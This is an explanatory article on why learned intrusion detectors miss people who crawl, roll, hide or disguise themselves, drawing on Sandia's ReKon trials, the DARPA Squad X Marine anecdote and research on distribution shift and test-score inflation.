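# How People Evade Learned Motion and Intrusion Sensors

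## How does a learned sensor decide that someone is there?

A learned detector is a sensor paired with a trained model that uses the sensor's signal to decide whether a target, usually a person or a vehicle, is present. These detectors are used, or might be used, at sites such as power stations, chemical plants, borders and military bases. Older alarm sensors compare one measured quantity with a fixed limit, so enough vibration or change in reflected energy sets them off, whatever the cause. A learned detector gets its rule from examples. Engineers collect many recordings with and without people, and a training program adjusts the model until its output separates the two.

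People evade a trained detector by changing their behaviour or appearance so that it misses them. Some keep still or move very slowly. Others pass as an animal or part of the scenery, or change the shape and surface that the sensor picks up. Each method affects a particular step in the processing between the scene and the alarm.

### From the scene to the alarm

*Perimeter Intrusion Detection by Video Surveillance* (Lohani, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2022) describes the typical steps for processing video from a fixed camera, such as footage of a person walking across grass towards a fence. Most other sensors follow similar steps.

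The camera produces a grid of brightness values several times a second. Software then cleans up each image, for instance by evening out the contrast or filtering noise. Almost everything left is clutter, such as grass, shadows and moving branches, which the detector should ignore.

To set the clutter aside, many systems keep a background model, a running estimate of what the empty scene looks like. In a simple version the software stores an average brightness B for every pixel and updates it with each new image I:

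B(new) = (1 − a) × B(old) + a × I

The software keeps a running average of each pixel's value and tracks how much that value normally fluctuates. A small constant sets how quickly the average follows changes. A pixel that departs from its average by much more than its normal fluctuation counts as foreground, and neighbouring foreground pixels are grouped into a candidate object. Updating the average helps the detector adjust to gradual changes such as a sunset, but it also gradually absorbs an object that stays still into the background. Some systems instead compare successive images directly, and others use a trained model to search the whole image for people.

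The trained model then classifies the candidate by giving it a score, which is high when the candidate's features resemble those of people in the training examples and low when they resemble those of foxes, blown litter or shadows. Lohani and colleagues report that crawling figures, partly hidden figures and dark scenes remain difficult for the model.

One image is weak evidence, so tracking software links the candidates from image to image into a path. Something that crosses the grass steadily towards the fence scores higher than something that appears once and vanishes. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. An operator then receives a short video clip and judges whether the intrusion is real and whether to send anyone.

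Other sensors differ mainly in what they measure. A visible-light camera needs daylight or lamps. A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off, so it works in the dark, but it loses contrast when a person and the background have nearly the same temperature. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echo. The delay gives distance, and the change in frequency (the Doppler shift) gives speed towards or away from the antenna. Lidar times the reflections of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional map of points. A passive infrared sensor emits nothing and responds to changes in the infrared pattern across its field of view. Seismic sensors in the ground pick up the vibration of footsteps or wheels.

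Fibre-optic sensors detect pressure or vibration through changes in the light inside a cable on a fence or in the soil. In distributed acoustic sensing, an instrument sends pulses down the fibre and times the faint light that scatters back. Light that returns after time t comes from a distance z = ct/(2n), where c is the speed of light in a vacuum, n is the factor by which the glass slows it, and the 2 accounts for the trip out and back. In *Sagnac-Assisted Enhanced φ-OTDR for Distributed Acoustic Sensing*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of sensing on 10 km of fibre, using trained models to sort each segment of signal into one of six classes, including background.

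### Probability of detection and nuisance alarms

Probability of detection, one of two numbers security engineers use to describe a detector's performance, is the share of real intrusions that raise an alarm. Testers estimate it by sending people through the detection zone and counting how many are detected. A short run of successes supports only a modest claim. If the true probability were 90%, the chance of 30 detections in 30 attempts would be 0.90^30, or about 4%. A tester who sees 30 out of 30 can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true probability is at least about 90%. With 20 out of 20, that lower bound falls to 86%.

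The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear sites, treats a 90% probability of detection at 95% confidence as acceptable in its draft guide *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023). Any such figure applies only to the conditions of the test. According to the trade publication IFSEC Global, it depends on factors including the target's size, speed and orientation, the weather, and the sensor's sensitivity setting.

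A nuisance alarm is one set off by something real but harmless, such as rain, foliage or an animal. The nuisance alarm rate is the number of nuisance alarms in 24 hours, usually for one zone, a stretch of perimeter with its own alarm. The NRC draft gives a design goal of at most one nuisance alarm per zone per day. It counts false alarms, which have no known cause, separately.

Some research papers use "nuisance alarm rate" for a different quantity. Wang and colleagues report a rate of 5.00% for their best model, alongside 89.79% accuracy, where the rate is the share of background samples that the model mistook for threats. At that rate, a perimeter with 1,000 background events a day would have 50 nuisance alarms daily. Their test set was balanced across the classes, but they note that background disturbances far outnumber threats on a real perimeter.

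Moving the threshold changes both numbers at once. Imagine a site with 1,000 harmless events a day and one intrusion a year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that harmless events receive scores scattered around 0 and intruders receive scores scattered around 4, each in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Three choices of threshold then give these results:

| Threshold | Harmless events that raise an alarm | Nuisance alarms a year | Probability of detection |
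| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.3 | 1% | 3,650 | 95% |
| 3.1 | 0.1% | 365 | 82% |
| 3.7 | 0.01% | about 37 | 61% |

Going from the top row to the bottom removes 99 of every 100 nuisance alarms and more than a third of the detections. Even in the bottom row, only about one alarm in 60 is real, because intrusions are so rare. Their rarity also makes accuracy a poor measure, since a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 365,000 of the year's 365,001 events correctly.

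A better detector widens the gap between the scores of intruders and those of harmless events. If intruders scored around 5.4, only 0.01% of harmless events would still exceed the threshold in the bottom row, and the probability of detection would return to 95%. Engineers turned to machine learning hoping to widen the gap in this way.

### Why simple sensors were not enough

The US Border Patrol began burying seismic and magnetic sensors along the border in the early 1970s and had more than 11,000 by 2005. The sensors could not tell a person from an animal or bad weather. *A Review of Remote Surveillance Technology Along U.S. Land Borders* (2005), by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General, examined a five-day sample. In three sectors on the south-west border, the sensors produced 29,710 alerts, 252 of which led to an apprehension.

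Nobody established a cause for 62% of the alerts, often because no agent was free or the agent arrived too late. Some of those alerts may have come from people who got across. About 92% of the alerts with a known cause came from local traffic, trains, animals, weather, faulty equipment and similar sources. The sample cannot show how many people the sensors missed altogether, but it does show that the high nuisance alarm rate led agents to spend many hours on harmless events. Russell and Stern observe in *Advancing Intrusion Detection Sensor Performance Using Deliberate Motion Analytics* that guards in that position grow complacent about alarms. They present a method that combines several sensors to pick out purposeful movement.

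Operators can reduce the number of alarms from a simple sensor by making it less sensitive, which is the trade-off in the table above. Dabling, Andersen and McLaughlin (2013), in *Design and Evaluation of the ReKon™*, write that this compromise "always provides an advantage to the adversary". Their alternative was to leave the sensors sensitive and have a trained model sort the alarms. Sanders (1990) had already reported a neural network for the same job in *Reduction of Nuisance Alarms in Multiple Phenomenology Perimeter Protection Systems*.

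### The ReKon perimeter

In 2012, Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, and an industrial partner built ReKon, a prototype stretch of barrier, at Sandia's test centre in Albuquerque. It had a fence vibration sensor, infrared beams across a maintenance gap, a camera with motion detection, seismic ground sensors and a fibre-optic cable that signals a break. The team recorded nuisance alarms for about 99 days and had people try to get past the barrier by climbing, cutting, crawling, tunnelling and bridging.

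*Smart Barrier Design and Evaluation*, a later summary from Sandia National Laboratories, gives the result that people usually cite. A conventional system produced about 8.86 nuisance alarms a day. With machine learning, there were about 0.02 a day, but the system missed one detection out of 133.

The two rates do not cover the same equipment. The 8.86 counts every sensor on the barrier, and 6.73 of it consists of alarms whose cause nobody could identify. The machine-learning analysis covered only events that the fence sensor or the infrared beams had triggered, with the other sensors as supporting evidence. Dabling and colleagues also give a comparison restricted to those two sensors:

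| How the system combined its sensors | Alarms a day without an intruder | Attacks detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one sensor can raise the alarm | 1.78 | 133 of 133 |
| Fixed rule: two kinds of sensor must agree | 0.16 | 95 of 133 |
| Trained model weighs all the evidence | 0.02 | 132 of 133 |

The drop from 1.78 to 0.02 is still roughly ninetyfold. The 1.78 figure slightly favors the conventional system because it excludes 383 alarms that the team attributed to a loose sign flapping on the fence.

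Sensor fusion means combining the signals of several sensors in one decision, and the middle row of the table shows how it can fail. When two kinds of sensor must agree to raise an alarm, an intruder whom either kind misses gets through. The trained model did not require this agreement. It received details as well as yes-or-no alarms: which infrared beams an object had blocked, how strongly the fence had shaken, what kind of object the camera software reported and with what confidence, and the wind and rain at the time.

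Weather data greatly improved the model's recognition of real alarms from the fence sensor. In repeated trials on random splits of the data, the model recognised about 34% of them using only the fence signal, about 97% with weather data added, and about 99% with the camera and ground sensors as well. With weather data, the model could learn that a shake of a given strength means something different on a still night than in a gale.

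The 0.02 figure rests on two nuisance alarms, out of 780 in the monitoring period, that the model failed to dismiss. Rabbits lingering in the maintenance gap caused both. The evidence comes from 1,813 events recorded at one short barrier in one season. The team had to run the model afterwards on logged data because some of the sensors did not release the necessary detail in real time. ReKon supports the claim that learning can remove most nuisance alarms at a site whose nuisances the model has learned from, but it is weaker evidence about other sites.

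### What the filter costs

A filter that has learned to ignore harmless things may also ignore a person who resembles them. In one set of ReKon's trials, people crawled on their bellies through the infrared beams. The beams registered all 40 attempts, but the trained model dismissed six as nuisances. Some of the trials took place while the ground sensors were out of order. The training data included no crawls under those conditions, and the most similar events in it were caused by rabbits.

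Dabling and colleagues fixed this by adding four artificial examples of such a crawl to the training data, after which the model caught all 40. They added 21 artificial examples in all, and the figures in the table above include them. The team knew which kinds of event were missing when it wrote the examples, so the model's better scores reflect help with attacks that somebody had already thought of.

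The same remedy failed for the fence. The model missed four of 30 trials in which testers cut the fence only briefly, because the faint signal resembled wind. When the team added artificial examples of these brief cuts, the model began to misclassify wind as an intrusion again. The misses were less serious than they sound, because the testers had stopped too early to open a usable hole. But the sensor's data lacked the detail needed to distinguish brief cuts from wind, and relabelling could not add it.

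Suppose, using the bell curves from earlier, that intruders in general score around 4 but one who moves like an animal scores around 2. If the threshold is set so that 1% of harmless events trigger an alarm, the detector catches that intruder about 37% of the time. If it is set so that only 0.01% do, the detector catches him about 4% of the time. The site's published probability of detection would not reflect this if its testers had always walked upright.

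### What the model has seen

How a learned sensor treats a rabbit or a crawling person depends heavily on the examples it learned from. The range of those examples, together with their frequencies, is called the model's training distribution. For example, the UK Home Office's i-LIDS "sterile zone" recordings, which Lohani and colleagues describe as the only dataset dedicated to detecting intruders, show two fenced sites, each from one camera. One or two people at a time walk, run, crawl or roll towards the fence, sometimes with a ladder, at three distances and in varied weather, while foxes, bats, rabbits and blown litter provide distractions. A model trained only on these recordings would have a training distribution of two fences, certain kinds of approach and certain British animals, each as common as it was in the recordings.

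Distribution shift is a difference between the examples a model encounters in use and those it was trained on. Moving a sensor to a new site can cause it. *DUPLE* (2025), a paper on fibre-optic perimeter security, addresses the problem that recognition becomes unreliable when a monitoring system moves from one field deployment to another. A shift can also occur when the kinds of event stay the same and only their frequency changes, as when rabbits multiply in spring or a quiet road becomes busy.

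An input is out of distribution when it is unlike anything in the training examples. This is a matter of degree, since a crawling person shares some features with a walking person and others with a rabbit. An ordinary classifier has no separate output for unfamiliar inputs. It still computes a score from the sensor's readings, and the detector compares that score with the usual threshold.

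## What happened when Marines tried to reach DARPA's robot unseen?

Eight US Marines approached a robot that engineers had trained to notice people, and it detected none of them. This is the best-known case of people evading a learned detector. The robot belonged to Squad X, a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. The only source for the story is one man's account, which leaves out much that an engineer would want to know.

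### Six days of walking and one day of tricks

Infantry on foot cannot carry the heavy sensors that aircraft and vehicles use. DARPA started Squad X Core Technologies to develop lighter equipment for them and awarded the first contracts to nine organisations, according to DARPA's *Squad X Core Technologies Takes First Steps toward Improving Capabilities* (2015). One aim was to detect threats while the squad moved at its usual pace, mostly walking with occasional bursts of speed. The military technology site C4ISRNET (2015) gives the intended sensing range as 1,000 metres.

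The robot was meant to notice people approaching the squad. Phil Root, the Army officer who managed the programme, said this is harder than noticing vehicles because a tank still looks like a tank when it moves, but a walking person looks different from a standing one, and a person with a weapon looks different again. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* reports that a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the robot to supply training data.

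On the seventh day, the Marines played a game in which the robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle and anyone who could touch it undetected would win. PC Gamer's *Marines use Metal Gear cardboard box trick to fool AI robot* reprints Root's description of their methods. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres. Two hid under a cardboard box and giggled the whole way. One "field-stripped a fir tree and walked like a fir tree", with little but his smile visible. The passage does not describe the other three Marines' methods.

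The 300-metre figure may be imprecise. A forward roll covers perhaps two metres, so each somersaulting Marine would have needed about 150 rolls to cover that distance.

### One witness and many retellings

Root told the story to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst and Army veteran, who published it in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, posted an excerpt on Twitter about six weeks before the book came out. News sites took the story from that excerpt, so their articles do not corroborate one another.

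The outline of the story is believable because Root was in a position to know and the story doesn't flatter his own programme. DARPA also came close to confirming it. A spokesperson told Business Insider (*Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box*, 2023) that the passage appeared to refer to an early prototype test in Squad X Core Technologies, which concerned the detection of approaching people. The spokesperson had not read the book and gave no date or detection figures.

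The trial probably took place between 2016 and 2018. DARPA announced the first contracts in December 2015, when Christopher Orlowski managed the programme. Root talks about the game as the person in charge, which suggests it happened later. BAE Systems (2020) described Squad X Core Technologies as completed by June of that year, and DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) schedules the individual technologies, including sensor fusion, for completion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2018. An "early prototype" would normally come before that.

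Root was probably speaking from memory some time later. Task & Purpose calls him deputy director of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, a post he took up in June 2019, according to DARPA's *Dr. Phil Root*.

Marines tested Squad X equipment for a week at Twentynine Palms, California, in 2018, but some details of that test don't fit the game. DARPA's *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018) describes squads moving through combat scenarios with robots and drones, and doesn't mention a game. The test was also part of a companion programme, Squad X Experimentation, and took place in the Mojave Desert, where fir trees are hard to find. Lockheed Martin's system in that test used robots to locate enemy positions, so the company could plausibly have built the robot in the game, but this is a guess.

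Several details changed as the story spread:

- Task & Purpose's headline turned the robot into a security camera, and PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* also made the US Army the tester. Both articles have Marines standing behind trees. The only tree in Root's account was walking.
- Kotaku replaced the somersaults with cartwheels and added running to the training data, which in Scharre's text consisted of people walking.
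- Business Insider credits the Marines with devising the game. Root's own words, "I wanted to see, game on, what would happen", suggest that it was his idea.

More importantly, PetaPixel changed the source of the explanation for the failure. It credits Root with saying that the system had learned to detect people walking, but not people somersaulting, hiding in a box or disguised as a tree. Business Insider attributes that explanation to Scharre. It is an author's interpretation of an anecdote, without an engineer's analysis of the robot's data.

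### What each trick probably removed

Scharre's explanation is plausible, and identifying the cues each trick removed makes it more specific. Those cues have to be inferred, because the published accounts do not describe the robot's sensors. Robots in a later Squad X test carried a mix of real and simulated equipment that included ground radar and cameras, according to DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019).

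A walking person has a tall, narrow outline and legs that swing in a regular rhythm. A model trained on six days of people walking could learn to rely heavily on both. A person doing somersaults loses that rhythm and curls into a ball about half as high, unfolding briefly between rolls. They still wear clothes, give off body heat and move towards the robot. A rolling body would still return a radar echo, but without the pattern of Doppler shifts that swinging arms and legs produce.

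The box hid more, covering the Marines' outline, limbs and clothing, and it would have blocked most of their body heat from a thermal camera. Only a large moving object remained visible. Anyone within earshot would have noticed the giggling, so either the robot had no microphone or its software didn't use the sound.

The fir tree covered the Marine's body with needles and broke up its outline. The foliage may also have counted as evidence against a person being there. If the training images had trees in the background, the model had learned to treat foliage as clutter, and a Marine covered in it would have looked more like clutter than like a person. This is mimicry, or evasion by resembling something the detector treats as harmless.

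None of the tricks hid the fact that something was approaching. A box crossing a road differs from the background model just as a person does, so a simple motion sensor would probably have raised an alarm for all five Marines whose methods Root described, but also for every passing dog. The robot's trained model was presumably meant to filter out such harmless movement, and on this reading it filtered out the Marines too. The trained model at Sandia's ReKon barrier filtered out six belly crawls in the same way.

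In *Knock, knock. Who's there?*, the journalist Adam Stone reports Root's account of how a Squad X ground robot supported its judgement that someone was a threat. The robot showed its operator the motion it had detected, a still image and any weapon it had recognised. Engineers had also trained it to prioritise doors and windows so that it could find people as they came out. If the robot in the traffic circle worked similarly, a moving box would have supplied only the motion, and would have come from a direction the robot wasn't trained to prioritise.

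### Other explanations for the misses

Narrow training could have produced this result, but so could a detection threshold that was too high, images that were too coarse, or tracking that was too weak to link one sighting to the next.

It is hard to choose between these explanations mainly because no account mentions a control test in which Marines walked normally towards the robot on the seventh day, over the same ground and with the same settings. Without that comparison, nobody can say how often the robot detected ordinary walkers. The eight Marines also made at most six independent attempts, because two pairs each shared a trick. Even if nobody used a trick, a detector that caught only one walker in five would miss six in a row about 26% of the time (0.8^6).

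Momentary bad luck is an unlikely explanation, however. Walking 300 metres takes about three and a half minutes, in which a camera recording ten images a second would take about 2,100 of them. Somersaulting would take longer. To miss a Marine for that long, the robot must have had a fault that persisted from image to image. All four candidates could do this, but they would leave different traces:

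| Possible fault | An ordinary walker on the same day | What the robot's logs would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow training | Detected | Low scores for the disguised Marines, even at close range |
| High threshold | Often missed | Scores for walkers that fall just short of an alarm |
| Low resolution | Missed far away, detected nearby | Scores that climb as a person approaches |
| Weak tracking | Probably detected, because a walker's shape changes little | High scores in single images that never join into a path |

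Low resolution probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the Marines had to come close enough to touch the robot. If a camera spread 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, a person 1.8 metres tall would fill about 11 pixels from head to foot at 300 metres, and a tucked body about half that. The model would have little detail to use at that distance, whatever the Marine did. At 30 metres the same person would fill about 110 pixels, which is plenty. Coarse images could therefore have hidden the Marines for most of the route, but should not have hidden them at the end.

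Weak tracking is harder to rule out as an explanation, particularly for the somersaults. A rolling body changes shape every second or so, and software that relies on an object looking much the same from one image to the next might keep losing the track and starting a new one. The system would then never gather enough evidence for an alarm, even if the model recognised a person each time the Marine unfolded. Adding somersaults to the training data would not fix this tracking problem.

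Detection also depends on the threshold and the training together, as it did for the intruder who moved like an animal in the earlier bell-curve example. A robot with the same narrow training might have caught some of the Marines if its designers had accepted more nuisance alarms.

Narrow training is still the most likely main cause. It explains why three very different disguises worked at close range, where poor resolution would have mattered least. But this explanation assumes the robot was reasonably good at detecting people walking normally, which a control run would have tested.

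Unlike most intruders, the Marines had also spent six days around the robot, and may have noticed what it responded to.

### What came after

The DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider that the team's detection ability in the next experiment "exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment". That may well be true, but the spokesperson gave no figures and did not say whether anyone tried somersaults or boxes again.

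Scharre told Task & Purpose that the field was advancing quickly and that the game did not show what AI could do in 2023. He also argued more broadly that algorithms are brittle and that an enemy will always look for cases they handle badly. The prototype's age does not undermine that broader claim, but one afternoon's game with one robot is weak evidence for it.

Squad X later tested appearance more systematically. With help from the Defense Department's Test Resource Management Center, the team mounted AI on drones and had it try to identify Marines wearing different camouflage uniforms in different environments. AFCEA's *AI and Attack Radios Teach DARPA Unexpected Lessons* reports mixed results, with the Marines blending well into the background in some cases. The article does not give detection rates or specify which uniforms worked or where, so it does not show how well camouflage works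 against a trained model.

Root was more interested in the recordings. The camouflage test produced gigabytes of data, and the programme's final experiment produced nearly a terabyte. A company would need Marine uniforms and access to the same places to collect the same material, and each competitor would have to repeat the work. Root argued that the Defense Department should own such data, give it to industry for training, and add to it whenever troops hold an exercise. A unit's AI would then improve as the unit trained, and the department might certify the two together.

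Shared data would address a real weakness in how the robot learned. A contractor that starts afresh with a few days of data on Marines walking will probably have a narrow range of training examples, and a common archive would add many more places, seasons and kinds of clothing. But even a large archive would show people somersaulting towards a sensor or sharing a cardboard box only if someone had deliberately staged and recorded it, because troops on a routine exercise have little reason to do either.

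## Why does narrow training leave gaps that test scores hide?

On an ordinary day, sensors at a guarded site record many people walking and hardly any crawling. A model trained on these recordings can detect crawlers poorly and still test well, because the tests usually use the same kind of recordings. The test score measures average performance, so it can be high even when the detector misses one approach, which is all an intruder needs.

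### Average and worst-case error

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error over the training examples. Suppose that p(b) is the share of examples showing people who approach with behaviour b, and m(b) is the detector's miss rate for that behaviour. Then:

average miss rate = sum over all behaviours of p(b) × m(b)

Real training programs minimise a smoother penalty and also count false detections, but they weight behaviours by frequency in the same way. An intruder who knows the detector's weak points is interested in a different quantity:

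worst-case miss rate = the largest m(b) among the behaviours the intruder can manage

The shares p(b) do not appear in the second formula. A behaviour that makes up a tiny part of the test can decide the outcome of a real intrusion, as in this invented example:

| Behaviour | Share of the test set | Probability of detection | Contribution to the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walking | 98% | 99% | 97.02 points |
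| Running | 1.5% | 95% | 1.43 points |
| Crawling | 0.5% | 10% | 0.05 points |

The contributions add up to an average of 98.5%, but the detector catches an intruder who crawls only 10% of the time.

Training does little to correct this. Raising the figure for crawlers from 10% to 90% would add 0.4 points to the average, while raising the one for walkers from 99% to just 99.5% would add 0.49. If the model can improve in only one of these ways, training is more likely to improve its results on walkers.

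The test may also contain too few crawlers to measure the problem. Only five of the 1,000 people in this test set crawl. If the detector misses all five, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the true probability of detecting a crawler is below about 45%. Demonstrating a 90% probability takes about 30 crawls, so a tester sampling at random from the same mix would need about 6,000 people.

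Behaviours that never occur in the data don't affect the average. The Marines' somersaults were probably among them. A model's response to such behaviour is a by-product of what it learned from other examples, and may be good or bad.

The worst case also depends on what the intruder can do. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes an adversary by its goal, its strategy space (the changes it may make) and its knowledge of the model. Most intruders can crawl, but few can somersault for 300 metres. An intruder who doesn't know which behaviour works best has to guess or experiment, so their chance of evading the sensor is at most the worst-case miss rate.

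### People lying down

Kramer, Wachenfeld and von Stryk (2026), in *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion*, ran an experiment much like the invented example. They recorded people standing, walking, sitting and lying down, indoors and outdoors, with a lidar, a colour camera and a thermal camera. They trained each of ten detectors twice, once on all the training data and once without the people lying down, and tested both versions on the same recordings.

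Their measure is average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a detector finds more people and falls as it reports people who aren't there. A detection counts only if its box overlaps the person's true box by at least half. Three of the ten detectors give the pattern:

| Detector | Overall score, full training | Overall score, no lying people in training | Score on lying people, full training | Score on lying people, none in training |
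| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaintFusion (all three sensors) | 65.4 | 62.4 | 18.4 | 0.2 |
| CenterPoint (lidar only) | 53.4 | 49.4 | 23.8 | 0.1 |
| PV-RCNN (lidar only) | 38.6 | 39.7 | 12.0 | 0.3 |

PV-RCNN's overall score rose slightly, while its score on people lying down fell almost to zero. A buyer who saw only the overall scores would pick the version that can barely detect them.

After the removal, none of the ten detectors scored above 0.3 on people lying down, although three had already scored below 4. Scores for other poses also rose or fell between the two versions, sometimes by more than ten points, so any single figure is noisy, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all ten.

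The collapse in scores may overstate the danger for an alarm system, because a detector that drew an upright box around a lying person would fail the overlap rule but might still alert a guard. But the team took the training and test data from the same recording sequences, which made the test easier than a new site would be.

More footage may not supply the missing examples, because automatic labelling can discard them. In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) studied a system that finds construction workers in images, estimates the positions of their joints and rejects uncertain estimates. Of the 3,762 examples it kept, 84 (2.2%) showed workers kneeling, squatting or bent double.

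Four other methods of identifying these poses, including the shape of the box and the appearance of the image, all suggested that the filter rejected them more often than other poses. Their pass rate was about a quarter to two-thirds of the rate for other poses. If those ratios are right, these poses made up 3% to 8% of the examples before filtering. The true share is uncertain because the team had not checked the four methods by hand on rejected images, and people whom the first detector missed never reached the filter. Still, the system plausibly discards people whose poses are hard for it to interpret, which removes the examples most needed to train a later detector.

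### Shortcuts and the tank legend

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. If every person in the training data walks upright and nothing else there is tall and narrow, a model that detects tall, narrow shapes will score as well as one that detects people, and an outline is easier to compute than anatomy. The two models will also score the same on a test that uses similar recordings. They give different answers only when someone crawls or when a tall, narrow object that isn't a person blows past.

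In the most famous illustration, a story about tanks, the US Army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. It performs perfectly, even on photographs the researchers had held back from training, but does no better than guessing on a new set. Someone then notices that all the original photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

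The tank story is a legend, and nobody has found a documented source for it. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects the versions, shows how much they differ. The tanks appear in sunshine in some and under cloud in others. The network distinguishes American tanks from Russian ones in some versions, and real tanks from plywood ones in others. The cue it relies on may be the angle of the shadows or the way a laboratory developed the film.

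The earliest printed version in the collection is from 1992, by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who call the story a "legend". Jeff Kaufman also quotes that version in *Detecting Tanks*, where he looks for the original study. Hubert also told the story in a book that year without calling it a "legend".

The company Philco-Ford did research on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s. Laveen Kanal, who worked on it, recalled that the results were good enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The project's reports describe a processing step that removed absolute brightness, which would have made the weather hard to learn. The essay suggests that the legend grew out of a speculative question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a 1960s conference.

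In a related, documented case, researchers deliberately trained a network badly, so that it told wolves from dogs by the snow behind the wolves. They wanted to see whether people would notice. The experiment shows that a network can learn such a shortcut, but not how often this happens by accident.

Wildlife cameras provide better evidence. These camera traps are fixed in place and triggered by heat or motion, so each one photographs the same background for months, as a perimeter camera does. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used images from twenty of them to train models on some locations and test them on others. The models generalised poorly to the new locations, and those that classified the animals did worst. Intrusion detectors also classify when they distinguish a person from a fox, so they may have the same problem.

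Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, wrote that accuracy in a new region sometimes "falls off catastrophically", and blamed both the changed background and species the model had never seen. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) combined these two difficulties in a public competition, and its organisers concluded that the methods of the time could not handle them. The problem persists, and *WildIng* (2026) is a model built specifically to handle a change of region. Its tests use images from the African savanna and the deserts and woodlands of the American south-west.

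### Confidence on unfamiliar input

A model that became less confident whenever it met something strange would at least give the operator a warning. Ordinary classifiers don't reliably do this. Many of them compute a raw score z from the input and convert it to a confidence between 0 and 1:

confidence that this is a person = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The raw score reflects which side of a learned boundary the input falls on and how far it is from that boundary. It doesn't measure how far the input is from the training examples.

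Suppose a model has learned to detect people from one cue, an object's height divided by its width. It computes z = 4 × (ratio − 1.5) and uses the logistic function to convert z to a confidence that the object is a person. A walking person with a ratio of 3 gets 99.8%, and a fox with a ratio of 0.7 gets 3.9%. A person crawling flat with a ratio of 0.4 gets 1.2%, so the model rates the crawler as less likely to be a person than the fox.

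That 1.2% could be accurate across the training data, if about one in 80 objects that flat was a person. But it doesn't apply to an intruder who decides to crawl, because he isn't a random draw from those objects.

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, searched systematically for unfamiliar inputs by rendering 3D models of everyday objects in unusual positions. Image classifiers recognised these objects easily in normal positions but got 97% of the possible poses wrong. Photographs mostly show objects in the remaining 3%, which explains how the classifiers could do so well on standard tests.

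More than 99% of the poses that fooled one classifier also fooled two others trained on the same photographs, and 75.5% fooled an object detector trained on a different collection. An intruder might therefore be able to find weaknesses in a publicly available model that the site's own detector shares. However, the experiment used rendered objects and older models, and it did not measure how often a detector misses people.

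Experimental US Air Force target-recognition software overestimated its accuracy in a test that Defense One reported in 2021 in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The software first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right perhaps 25% of the time. Major General Daniel Simpson said, "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time."

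Simpson's 90% referred to the software's confidence, though people sometimes quote it as the success rate the Air Force expected. He may have meant that its average confidence was 90%, or that it was confident in nine cases out of ten. The test is a good example of a confident model being wrong, but the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so we can't tell which change caused the failure. The article also doesn't give the number of trials.

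### Scores that do not carry over to new places

Test scores are also too high when the test images are nearly the same as the training images. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) looked for overlaps in two public collections of aerial images used to develop search-and-rescue drones. In one, a repackaged collection of mountain photographs, 66 of the 103 test images were byte-for-byte copies of training images. In the other, a thermal collection, they inferred 39 blocks of recording from the file names, and all 39 had images in both the training and test sets.

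They trained a small detector on the thermal images and set its threshold to allow one false detection in every ten images. With the published training and test sets, it found 32.7% of people. When they kept whole blocks out of training and tested on those, it found 12.3%. They call the comparison exploratory because the two tests also differ in other ways, but the second is closer to what a drone over unfamiliar ground would face.

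A larger standard detector did much better on the held-out thermal blocks, finding 54.5% of people. But when it was trained on the mountain images, its thresholds didn't carry over to new locations, where it produced 1.7 to 3.4 times the allowed number of false detections. A site with this problem has a strong reason to raise the threshold, which also lowers the probability of detection.

Home fall sensors can fail in the same way. *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (2026) tests two conventional detectors for low-resolution thermal video, a trained model and a simpler rule, both built from laboratory recordings. In laboratory recordings of other people, the model detected 100% of falls and the rule detected 94%. Each reported a fall in 1.1% of the recordings without one.

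In an occupied home, one detector caught six of nine visible falls and raised about 14 false alarms in 24 hours. The other caught seven and raised about 24. Nine falls are too few to judge reliably how often the detectors miss one, since a detector that catches 94% of falls would miss two or more out of nine about 10% of the time. The false alarms are stronger evidence. The first detector reported falls in 45 of 395 clips of ordinary life (11%), and the second in 76 (19%).

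The best-known military case is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about it, told The Wire China that the algorithms eventually became good enough in desert conditions. In the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green, accuracy dropped to 30% or lower. In Ukraine in 2022 the algorithms failed to recognise tanks, or objects in snow.

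The US military responded by collecting new satellite images and having its contractors retrain the algorithms. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes how they used pictures of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. Detection scores, which had fallen to between 10% and 30%, began to recover. The recovery is better evidence for narrow training than the original failure, because retraining changed the algorithms but not the tanks. It isn't conclusive, since the number of images and probably the weather also changed during that time.

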